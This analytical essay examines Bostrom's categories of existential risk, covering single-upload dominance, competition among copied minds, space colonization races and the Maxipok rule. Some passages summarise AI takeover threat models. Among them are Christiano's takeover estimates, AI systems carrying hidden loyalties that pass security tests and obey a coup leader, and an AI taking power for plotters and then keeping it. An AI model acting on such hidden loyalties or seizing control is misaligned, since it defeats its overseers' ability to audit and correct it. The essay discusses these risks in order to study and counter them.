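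Christiano opened the first lecture, as quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), by putting "a high risk" on an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that even an American president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and he did not think survival alone would make such a future acceptable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the following week, he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. These are one expert's judgements and, like Bostrom's 25 percent, do not come from a calculation that others can repeat.

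The argument for early superintelligence has shifted a long way since Bostrom, who wanted a superintelligence to help with the other risks on his list. According to the summary by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves work out how to keep a superintelligence under control while they are rapidly improving. He expects better graders, and fixes for the tricks that models find, to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. He also wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen.

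## How could one uploaded mind, or the few owners of a superintelligence, decide the future?

In two of the shrieks on Bostrom's list, the future turns out poorly because someone gets the future they wanted at everybody else's expense, not because of a programming mistake. That someone is a single human mind running on a computer in the shriek he ranked first, and may be a small group who own the first superintelligence and choose its goals in the one he ranked third.

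### One upload pulls ahead

In Bostrom's upload scenario, uploads arrive before anyone builds human-level AI. He assumed that a successful upload would keep the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. At first it would think no better than that person did, but software is much easier to improve than a brain. Its makers could run it faster, give it more computing resources or streamline its architecture.

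Once the upload was smart enough, it could find further improvements for itself, and each smarter version would be better at designing the next. If this process sped up suddenly, one upload would reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at a roughly human level. If that upload wanted no rivals, it could use its power to stop other people from uploading, and nobody could catch up.

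An uploaded mind could gain a large lead through speed alone. If it thought 1,000 times as fast as a human, a six-month head start over a rival team would give it 500 years of thinking time to prepare.

Thinking faster would not speed up the rest of the world, though. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would wait as long as anyone else for a chemical experiment or a new factory, and the wait would seem 1,000 times longer. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay that Bostrom cited, the economist Robin Hanson expected fast uploads to find computers slow and the Earth large, because messages would seem to take so long to cross it. He also suspected that a mind might go mad or lose its ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. The same upload could reach that limit within months. It could return to an earlier backup, but it would lose whatever it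 had learned since.

Bostrom wrote that the upload might shut others out if it were "bent on" doing so, but he did not claim that it would be hostile. If it helped everyone else to follow it, the result would not be a shriek. A selfish upload would cause a shriek because posthumanity would arrive, but in a form shaped by one egoist, whose preferences probably cover only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable.

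Bostrom added in brackets that in the worst case those preferences would be "worse than worthless". A ruler who cared only about chess might fill the world with chess and leave out nearly everything else of value. A ruler who enjoyed cruelty might fill it with suffering, which would be worse than an empty universe. Uploading makes the cruel future easier to imagine. As Hanson pointed out, someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, and thieves might run millions of stolen copies as slaves. Bostrom classed both kinds of future as shrieks, though his definition of a shriek, a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable, fits the chess world better.

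### A crowd of copies instead of one winner

Hanson started from the same condition as Bostrom, but his scenario had billions of workers instead of one ruler. After nine years in AI research, he thought designing a human-level mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. Uploading could be easier because it resembles moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language well can do that without understanding the program itself. Uploaders would likewise need accurate models of small brain units, such as cells or synapses (the connections between cells), but not a theory of how those units produce a mind.

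In Bostrom's scenario, the upload redesigns its own architecture. In Hanson's, nobody yet knows how to redesign a mind, so people speed uploads up and copy them instead. Hanson thought the "upload era" would end once people could substantially modify minds or build human-level AI at a competitive price.

Hanson's main example was a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. A lender might pay for the copy's computer in return for a share of its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, making another copy is worthwhile, so the number of lawyers rises and their pay falls to about the lowest wage that any capable upload will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one woman. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so that ordinary people who owned shares or land could grow richer while their wages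 collapsed. Bostrom classified the danger that competition among uploads would erode human values as a whimper.

He also compared a violent takeover by uploads to short people rising up one night to kill all the tall people. Most societies contain groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but they rarely try. The short people have tall friends, and they know that the blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live, work and trade among everyone else. He warned against banishing them to space or treating them as property.

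That reasonably answers the fear of a mass revolt, but it does little to answer the danger from Bostrom's upload. Short people would need one another's help to revolt, and they would still need a functioning society afterwards. A mind that could do without other people's labour would have neither reason to hold back. Copies of a mind might also conspire more easily than strangers. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal, though he thought others might fight constantly.

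Whether one upload could decide the future depends largely on how fast it can improve compared with how far behind its rivals are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two uploads improve at the same exponential rate and one starts 30 days before the other. With a lead of L days and a doubling time of D days, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 6 percent ahead and is just another competitor, but if it doubles every day, the leader is ahead by a factor of about a billion. Ability can't be measured this neatly, but the example shows why Bostrom made his scenario conditional on the process being sudden.

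Hanson's crowd of uploads is also less equal than it first appears. He thought the first few dozen people to upload might fill almost all jobs with billions of their copies, because they would have more experience and a proven record. Delay would make this worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first uploads would run faster and cost less to copy. He concluded that people should develop uploading sooner. If those few dozen families of copies acted together, the result could come close to the narrow future that Bostrom feared.

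### How far away is an upload?

Neither scenario is close. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. An upload in Bostrom's sense has to be an emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation, and it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

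Uploading a mind would first require a wiring map, or connectome, which researchers make by slicing a dead brain very thinly, imaging the slices and tracing every connection. They have complete maps only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. In September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). It includes all 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. The largest human sample imaged in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells.

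A map of the brain does not show how it behaves, and no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually at the same time. Models of the fly brain do predict some of the circuits for feeding and grooming. But most emulations so far keep their connection strengths fixed, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong. Such a model may act plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't learn or form new memories. It could not go through Bostrom's loop because it could not retain the improvements it found.

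Getting the rules of learning slightly wrong would cause subtler trouble. The memo compares the likely result to long-term drug use, which leaves a person recognizable but with changed emotions and personality. This matters because some people see uploads as a safer route to powerful machines, since an upload would start with human values and nobody would have to write them down. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that an upload would in a sense be "aligned or mostly-aligned" with people. But it also warns that an uploaded human would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, which is close to Bostrom's worry. Even a perfect copy would have only one person's values, and an imperfect copy might not keep those.

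An early upload would also be slow and expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one human brain in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors or their equivalent, mainly because its connections take up so much memory. By the memo's figures, running it 1,000 times faster would take roughly 4.5 million to 15 million such chips for the arithmetic alone, which is more than a tenth of the memo's forecast of 40 million in existence at the end of 2026. On current hardware, the transcending upload would therefore need the consent of several of the world's largest data-centre owners.

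The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away", and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the budget for mapping one human brain at about $100 billion. Scientists on a new Stanford project have a nearer goal. They plan to gather data for five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on it, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model that learned only to predict the data would be a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate it became.

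AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. In 1994 Hanson suggested that early uploads could write novels and do mathematics, since that work needs only crude hands and eyes. AI systems built without copying anyone's brain now do both, and Levent Alpöge used one of them, Claude, to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's mathematicians released in November 2026. If AI goes on to match people at everything else, it will almost certainly do so before anyone uploads a person. The LessWrong memo estimates that emulation would take at least about another year even then, because neurons have to grow and laboratories have to fix, slice and scan the tissue. The first upload would face many faster and cheaper machine minds, so it would be unlikely to outrun everyone.

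Most of Bostrom's mechanism, however, does not need an upload. Developers can already copy AI systems, run them faster and use them to help build their successors. Unlike an upload, these systems did not start out as a person with private ambitions. If human wishes prevail through them, they will be the wishes of whoever controls the systems, as in Bostrom's third shriek.

### The people who choose the goals

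In his entry on a repressive totalitarian regime, Bostrom suggested that a small group might form a world government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could select its goals. If that superintelligence arose suddenly and could take over the world, the future might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. Whether this would count as a shriek, he wrote, depends on those values.

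The faulty-goal shriek happens because the makers fail to give the machine the goals they intended, but in this scenario they succeed. Better methods for making AI do what its developers want would therefore reduce the first danger and could increase the second, because an obedient superintelligence is a more reliable tool for the people who give it orders.

Bostrom did not object to concentrated power as such. In his appendix he described a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-maker at the top, such as a democratic world government. A singleton could contain many different groups and ways of life. By his definition, a group that seized the world and then governed it generously would not have caused a shriek, because the category depends on the resulting future, not on who had the right to choose it. People who think everyone should have a say in the future will find this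 too forgiving. A good outcome would also depend heavily on the rulers' judgement, and rulers with mistaken convictions rarely know they are mistaken.

Some of Bostrom's policy advice could have helped such a regime. He saw a strong case for developing surveillance and ways of raising human intelligence "as vigorously as possible", because both could reduce many other risks. In a footnote he conceded that dictators could use surveillance and that enhancement could make evil people better at carrying out their plans, but he still judged both technologies well worth promoting. His remedy was the "two-way transparency" proposed by the writer David Brin, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. He did not explain how citizens would force a powerful agency to allow this.

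### Seizing power with AI

Bostrom left open how a small group that owned a superintelligence would come to rule. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest recent answer. Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, defended it at length in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

They argue that an ordinary coup can fail because a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and enough of them may refuse to take part. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. The leader of an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys, which would pass every security test and then act on the leader's orders. Or a few insiders might keep the strongest systems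 to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, gathering power until nobody could resist. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

To block these routes, they propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several parties. They also propose that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. An AI that refuses to help with a coup puts a rule above its owner's wishes, so developers who want protection from both faulty machines and ambitious owners can't aim for obedience alone.

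The argument is strongest when one company has a large lead. If several rival companies have comparable systems, each can help a government defend itself against the others, much as Hanson's many uploads would compete. If one company's systems began improving very quickly, the others might not be able to help in time. The hidden-loyalty route depends less on a lead, because an attacker could place weaker systems throughout an army or administration well before giving the signal. Hadshar has since warned that power might also concentrate without a coup, through slower changes such as growing inequality and a public that AI has made less able to understand what is going on.

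In Bostrom's scheme, a successful coup would be a shriek only if the regime spread across the world, kept power permanently and used advanced technology for a very narrow set of ends. A dictatorship in one country is a local disaster, and a short-lived world empire is endurable. AI could make it easier to keep power permanently. Past dictators died, and their guards sometimes changed sides, but a superintelligence could go on enforcing the same goals after everyone who chose them had died.

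Some people might welcome a human coup as better than an AI takeover. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thought that an attempted coup would reduce the chance of avoiding any takeover by a larger proportion than it reduced the chance of an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use human staff to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI had other goals, they would have given it an easy chance to take power for itself. The participant granted that a successful coup would be some evidence of well-behaved AI, since the AI would have taken over a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order.

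## How could evolution among machines erode what people value?

In the whimper that Bostrom ranked first, a civilization of uploads and machine minds begins well, but competition among its members gradually removes whatever made it good. Nobody imposes this future on everyone else, unlike in the scenarios of the selfish upload and the coup plotters. Bostrom laid out the reasoning in an eleven-step appendix, offered as "a suggestive narrative" and not as a proof. He gave a fuller version in a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which he first circulated as a draft in May 2001.

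### Why machine minds would evolve quickly

Bostrom first argues that life's progress on Earth from simple replicators to human beings is weak evidence that evolution will keep producing better things, because where evolution failed, nobody is around to notice. Humanity's long survival is weak evidence for the same reason.

People are still evolving, but too slowly to notice, because a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost at once, and the copies would need no childhood. In the companion paper, Bostrom suggested that a population of uploads might double in days or less. Such minds could also predict which of their traits would lose out to competitors and drop those traits immediately.

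Bostrom thought people misjudge this risk because they live in an unusual period. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly anyone does, because human desires evolved before sperm banks existed. Incomes have been able to rise for two centuries because people reproduce slowly and don't try to have as many children as they can. Minds that copied themselves freely would end that period, much as Hanson expected copying to drive down the wages of uploaded lawyers.

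The rest of the argument depends on the fifth step, that the activities people value may not be the productive ones. Minds that used resources on "hobbies", Bostrom's word for activities that are unproductive or less productive than they could be, would have less left for growth than minds that did not. Humans presumably play because play helped their ancestors, but it might not help a machine. The most productive work might not even involve consciousness.

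### What might disappear

Bostrom described two ways this could happen. In the first, uploads learn to separate their minds into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only when doing its accounts might rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping the skill, then rent a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make its personal decisions. More efficient rivals would outcompete uploads that insisted on doing everything themselves. The resulting society could be rich and technically brilliant, yet contain nobody whose welfare mattered. He compared the modules and their combinations to companies and states, which can be very complex, though nobody supposes they feel pain.

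In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. Bostrom imagined them doing dull, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output.

The first scenario depends on modules from different minds fitting together, and Bostrom conceded that they might not. An arithmetic module might work well only with the language module it developed with, in which case the most efficient unit could still be something like a whole human mind. But he saw no reason to be confident of this.

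Bostrom also considered whether poetry and music might survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can bear, so peahens can trust it as a sign of quality, and the arts might serve a similar purpose. He doubted this for three reasons. First, much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. Second, auditors who could inspect a mind directly would be a more efficient guide to its quality, much as lenders rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. Third, extravagant displays need not be worth having. Chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

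The spread of farming, which Guive Assadi discusses in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is a partial parallel from human history. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, though probably few people would have chosen that outcome. The parallel supports Bostrom's claim that competition can make life worse for the competitors, but not his darker claim that what people value would vanish altogether, since farmers still sang and fell in love.

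### A gap of one percentage point

Steps six to eight concern what it means for one type to outcompete another, and an example with made-up growth rates makes the difference clear. Hobbyists begin with 99 percent of all resources and grow by 4 percent a year. Full-time producers begin with 1 percent and grow by 5 percent. The two groups are equal when 99 × 1.04ᵗ = 1.05ᵗ, which gives

t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 1.04) ≈ 480 years.

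The table shows what happens to the hobbyists in two cases. In the first, both groups grow by finding new resources, and neither takes from the other. In the second, total resources are fixed, so the producers can gain only at the hobbyists' expense. The shares change at the same rate in both cases.

| Year | Hobbyists' share | Their holdings if all growth is new | Their holdings if the total is fixed |
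|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 240 | 91% | 12,000 times as much | 92% of the original |
| 480 | 50% | 150 million times as much | About half |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 100 million billion times as much | Less than 1% |

In the first case, the hobbyists are outcompeted only in a relative sense. They become a small minority, but they are far richer than when they started. In the second case, they are heading for extinction.

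Secure property rights separate the two cases. In Bostrom's seventh step, nearly perfect enforcement of those rights would keep the hobbyists in the relative case, which "may or may not" be a whimper, depending on how much potential the winners waste. By 2004 he was firmer and called the relative case a disaster too, because the producers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. A reader who cares only about how well the hobbyists live may well prefer his earlier view.

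The first case cannot go on for long. Bostrom noted that even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only roughly in proportion to the square of time, which is much slower than steady percentage growth. Once new resources ran short, the hobbyists would have to defend what they had against a much larger group, and he doubted that they would succeed. The producers might rob them openly, or get governments to pass laws in the producers' favour. Some hobbyists or their offspring might become producers, with too few producers becoming hobbyists to replace them. If a million people each want hobbyists to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay for it.

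The growth in the example could also be much faster: if machine minds gained 4 and 5 percent a day instead of a year, the producers would catch up in about sixteen months. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a whimper might take a relatively long time, but in the companion paper he warned that among uploads the long run "may actually be quite short". Although a whimper is gradual by definition, people might not have time to organize a response to this one.

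### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

One response is to stop full-time producers from ever existing. Uploaded minds could check each copy against the original to remove random errors. But Bostrom thought new types would still emerge as minds learned, added abilities or exchanged modules, and he assumed that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply. Preventing all this might require a society that forbade experiments and never changed, which would be close to the static world he listed among the crunches.

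His ninth step is to change the incentives instead. In the example, producers could give the hobbyists half a percent of their holdings each year. The producers would then grow by 4.5 percent a year, and the two groups would settle at equal shares. Bostrom preferred such taxes to bans because producers can be useful.

A local tax would fail. At equal shares, the society with the tax grows by 4.5 percent a year. A neighbour of the same size, made up only of untaxed producers, grows by 5 percent and is about ten times as large after 480 years. Competition between societies would then work against the tax, just as competition between individuals had worked against the hobbies. Only a power with no outside competitors could keep the tax for good, so Bostrom concluded that avoiding the whimper might require a singleton.

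A singleton need not be a government or impose one way of life. In his last step, Bostrom allows for a friendly superintelligence, and the companion paper adds a stable alliance of leading powers and a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. A singleton might step in only when something threatened its basic rules. To hold together across space, it could build a desire to obey those rules into every colonist it sent out, and delay colonization until it could do this reliably.

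The remedy for this whimper is a singleton that nobody outside can challenge, but the danger in the shrieks is a ruler or regime with that same feature. Bostrom acknowledged in 2004 that a singleton would increase the risk of a permanent, global and oppressive regime, and he left open whether anyone should promote one now. Choosing between the dangers would require estimating how likely competition is to end badly and how likely a singleton is to be a bad one. He gave neither estimate, and said he had no strong reason to think that competition would lead to the whimper by default.

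### Can people manage without one?

One of the two alternatives to a world government that Assadi names is strong coordination among many independent parties. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot a day, and policed the system themselves. On a larger scale, states agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Assadi and Bostrom differ partly in wording, since Bostrom would count an alliance able to enforce its rules on everyone as a singleton. An agreement among minds that can copy themselves in secret would also need much better monitoring than the fishers did, because they could see one another's boats.

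The other alternative is a strong advantage for defence. If a small community needs few resources to hold its territory against a much richer attacker, it can ignore competitive pressure and keep its hobbies. This is a gap in Bostrom's argument from ecology, in which a less efficient type has to lose a struggle for the same niche. He noted another gap himself, since advanced minds might be able to prove they had irrevocably bound themselves to an alliance, so some hobbyists might join the winning side and remain safe permanently. But he thought this a wasteful and risky way to reach what would in effect be a singleton.

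If competition is certain to decide the future when all three of Assadi's conditions are absent, then the chance that all three are absent is a rough lower limit on the chance of that outcome. For illustration, someone might give world government a 40 percent chance, strong coordination a 50 percent chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 50 percent chance if there is neither. The lower limit would then be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Such a future need not be bad, since Assadi defines it only as one that almost nobody would have chosen.

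Competition may look weaker today than it is, because technology has been changing too fast for less competitive practices to die out. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, apparently at some economic cost, and still survive. If technical progress eventually stops, there would be enough time for competition to eliminate such practices.

### The race for the stars

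Bostrom mentioned a related whimper in which colonists use up the resources of space in a race to claim them. He took the idea from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which Hanson tried to work out what an old wave of alien colonization would look like to astronomers. In Hanson's model, colonists send out "seeds" that settle "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists differ in what they want, and each colony decides for itself.

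Hanson then asked who would be at the front after many generations. Suppose colonies there launched more seeds than they needed to replace themselves. Some could trade a little of that surplus for speed and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until no surplus was left. If a colony launches N seeds, and one in A survives the journey on average, then N = A at the front, so each colony there founds an average of one new colony.

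Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who keep their ancestors' preferences abandon an oasis to chase the front instead of building a lasting civilization there. He left out slower waves of colonists with other preferences, and he thought that property rights and coordination among colonies needed further study. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a comparison with a model of much longer journeys. These involve few generations, so competition among colonists might lead to different strategies.

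Bostrom feared that nobody could stop such a race once it had begun. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that it could be prevented only while the region around Earth is still growing rapidly, because richer and better-equipped expeditions can then overtake colonists who break the rules. After growth slows, nobody can catch a fast colonist with a head start. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

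Hanson's later account is less bleak about the regions behind the front. He thought the race would select only weakly against colonists who sometimes left a few settlers at an oasis. Those settlers could easily repel invaders, and their descendants would spread to abandoned oases nearby, so regions far behind the front might be "lively and full". Since most of the colonized volume is eventually far behind the front, this matters more than the waste at the edge. It is less clear what the settlers would value, since they would descend from winners of the race and Hanson thought the habits of those who stayed would be somewhat arbitrary.

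### Race first, enjoy later

Hobbyists might avoid defeat by postponing their hobbies. In the earlier example, they would also grow by 5 percent a year if they worked full-time, and would keep 99 percent of resources for as long as they did so. Carl Shulman made this argument about space on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives, racing against "Locusts", who want only to expand. A probe must already carry a huge store of information, so an added instruction to create good lives at the end would weigh almost nothing. He estimated that it might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light year, less than the random differences between journeys.

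Over an infinite distance, even that would be decisive. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable, so the race has an end. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn up the last places they reached. Shulman thought that if they and the Locusts divided the universe equally, the result could still be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

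A commenter on the post agreed that the strategy could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. A third doubted that anyone would pay to send such probes, and thought that defending settled places might use up whatever the Eudaimonians had saved.

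Bostrom had already noticed that hobbyists might give up their hobbies to keep pace, and he counted this as part of the harm. Minds that foresaw defeat would cut back on what they valued before any rival overtook them, so the loss would come sooner. Postponing what they valued would preserve it only if the postponement eventually ended; otherwise it would be an early whimper. Shulman's race ends, but competition among minds in an economy on Earth may not, and after centuries of full-time work they may no longer want what they gave up. Error-correcting codes would keep a stored instruction intact, but that may not be enough if the minds that have to carry it out have changed.

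Paul Christiano once made a broader case for optimism, which Crawford (2024) reconstructs in *Should we expect the future to be good?*. If each generation creates the next according to its own values, the people who care most about the distant future will shape it most, and Christiano expected their values to be reasonably good. Crawford objects that fanatics also care about the distant future. In one run of his model, far-sighted people with good values begin as 1 percent of the population and spread 1.5 times as fast as ordinary people, while fanatics begin as 0.2 percent and spread 1.8 times as fast. The first group rises to just over 20 percent and then declines as the fanatics keep growing. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead for long, and he concludes only that nobody should be confident either way. But he does show that a good future depends on far-sighted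 people also having good values.

Fixing values early would prevent this kind of drift. Assadi suggests that AI able to do nearly all human work might preserve a civilization's values indefinitely, because such systems need not age, could correct errors in their own data and could be reset if their goals changed. The same systems would also preserve mistaken values, or those of fanatics who took control first. Bostrom proposed a milder protection for individual minds, in which an upload about to change itself could appoint a copy to oversee the change and undo it within a set time if the copy judged it to be for the worse.

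### Selection among AI systems

Some of Bostrom's conditions already hold, since developers can copy AI systems and replace them when a better version is ready. But so far people do the selecting, keeping the versions that do well in tests and that customers will pay for. The models don't own the computers they run on or decide how many copies to make, so they resemble bred animals more than wild ones. Breeding can still go wrong when the breeder measures the wrong thing, and Christiano worries about this fault in AI training.

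Competition between companies works differently, because no one is in charge of it. A firm that lets AI systems make its decisions may beat one that waits for human approval, and its rivals may then feel forced to do the same. This is Bostrom's outsourcing scenario with firms in place of uploads, and some recent writers fear that people could gradually lose their influence over events this way, even if no machine is hostile. In Assadi's version the workers are digital minds. Competition might make them more focused, more committed to their jobs, happier in their work or more afraid of doing it badly, and an employer who looked only at output could not tell whether they were happy or afraid.

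Bostrom suggested that governments might one day ban powerful AI with goals hostile to human values. He expected such laws to play only a supporting part, because minds that were acceptable when built could still give rise to unwelcome ones as they grew and interacted.

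## What did the four categories assume about a good outcome?

Bostrom needed some idea of what makes a future good in order to sort futures into existential disasters and "okay" outcomes. In 2002 he stated parts of that idea and left other parts unsettled. He took for granted that posthumanity is the goal, the assumption that people outside the transhumanist movement are most likely to question.

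### A contented world that goes no further

Suppose humanity settles into a peaceful, healthy and fair society at roughly today's level of technology, and an unbreakable tradition keeps it there until the ageing Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. This is a crunch by Bostrom's definition, however well people live.

Bostrom used posthumanity as the standard for a good outcome in 2002 without arguing for it, but he gave an argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which revised the classification. He argued that a society with far better technology could turn matter and energy into long, fulfilling lives much more efficiently, and could collect resources from far beyond the Earth. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, they would live 10¹⁸ years in total. Bostrom estimated that biological humans could live at least 10³⁴ years in total if they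 spread through the reachable universe. The contented society would achieve one part in 10¹⁶ of that.

People who agree on every fact about the future can still disagree about whether the contented society is a catastrophe. Someone who adds up lives will see it as an almost total loss, while someone who judges a society by how its own members fare will see it as one of the better things that could happen to humanity.

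"Technological arrest", the crunch in which the step to posthumanity proves too difficult, is odder still, because Bostrom's general definition requires something to curtail the potential of intelligent life. If posthumanity is impossible to reach, it was never part of humanity's potential, and people lose nothing by not reaching it. The entry makes better sense if the step is possible but so hard that people never manage it. Bostrom did not separate these cases, though he remarked that nobody could properly say human activities had caused the arrest.

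Bostrom then used the entry to defend technology. He wrote that people should not blame it for creating the greatest existential risks, because without it the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be "nil". This is true by definition. He defines a posthuman as a being greatly enhanced by technology, so a world without technology can never contain one and must end in a crunch. The claim is therefore not evidence of how dangerous a simpler life would be.

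Bostrom's own figures support a better argument. He reported that an object at least one kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or roughly 2,000 times in a billion years. Most of these objects would be too small to cause human extinction, which he thought would probably take one three to ten kilometres wide, but a large one is likely to hit over such a long time. Only people with telescopes and rockets could do anything about it. This is a good reason to keep some technology, but not to want radical changes to human minds and bodies.

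### Is it always better to exist?

Bostrom's definition of a bang assumes, as he acknowledged, that being alive is no worse than not existing. Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope that people will one day choose to stop having children, and in Greek myth Silenus told King Midas that it was better not to exist. Bostrom thought humanity was unlikely to act on such a view, but he accepted that a voluntary extinction should count as an existential disaster only if that view were mistaken.

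The assumption is reasonable as a general rule, but applying it to every future hides the exceptions. A world that a cruel upload has filled with suffering counts as a shriek, just like a merely disappointing one. In a note to the 2013 article, Bostrom allowed for risks of "hellish" severity, in which people's condition would be much worse than death, but said he would not explore them.

The omission affects Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of making an okay outcome as probable as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances are 10 percent for extinction, 1 percent for a future full of torment and 89 percent for an okay outcome. A new policy would cut the chance of extinction to 8 percent but raise the chance of torment to 2 percent. The chance of an okay outcome rises to 90 percent, so the policy is better under Maxipok. But if an okay future is worth 100, extinction 0 and torment minus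 300, the expected value falls from 86 to 84. Maxipok gives the wrong answer here because it treats every existential disaster as equally bad.

The Maxipok rule also treats every okay outcome as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research institute Forethought, rejects the rule partly for this reason. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or nowhere near that good. If many futures lie in between, people can do a great deal of good by improving a future that was already going to be acceptable, but Maxipok doesn't count that improvement.

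### Futures that fit nowhere

A bang must be fairly sudden, a crunch requires human life to continue, and a whimper can begin only after posthumanity has arrived. Suppose the world's population shrinks by 1 percent a year and never recovers. Eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 2,300 years. When that last person dies, intelligent life from Earth ends, which is an existential disaster by Bostrom's general definition, but none of the four categories covers it. A crunch is the closest match, but it applies only while someone is still alive.

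Bostrom came close to noticing the gap. He left "gradual loss of human fertility" off the list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely, not because it would be too slow. Voluntary extinction, which he discussed in the same passage, could also be slow, since the species would last about another century if everyone stopped having children tomorrow.

Speed also causes trouble with whimpers. Bostrom classed destruction by hostile aliens as a whimper because, by the time humanity met any, its civilization might be so large that conquering it would take a very long time. But a whimper is supposed to be a civilization evolving in a bad direction, which hardly describes being conquered. If aliens overran a small posthuman civilization in a week and enslaved the survivors, the outcome would be too quick for a whimper. It would not be a bang, because there would be survivors, or a crunch, because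 posthumanity would already have arrived. It might count as a shriek, but shrieks are meant for posthuman worlds that turn out badly from the start.

The border between crunches and shrieks is blurred for a different reason. Bostrom described posthumans as having "much greater" capacities and "much longer" lives than people today, but he did not say how much is enough. Suppose progress stops forever in a society whose members live to 150 and rely on machines for most of their thinking. Whether their future is a crunch or a shriek depends on whether they count as posthuman, and deciding that would be of no use to people who want to help them.

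### What counts as desirable

Bostrom left "desirable" undefined and relied on clear examples of shrieks. This works for a world remade to suit one selfish upload, but less well for a future that many people would be glad to live in.

Ten billion posthumans might live free, healthy and happy lives for centuries and decide to leave the rest of the galaxy untouched. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will call this a shriek, because almost all the available stars go unused, while someone who values wilderness may think it close to ideal. In another note from 2013, Bostrom considered what would follow if relieving wild animals' suffering were an important value. A technically advanced civilization that neglected the animals might then count as a badly flawed outcome, however well its own citizens lived.

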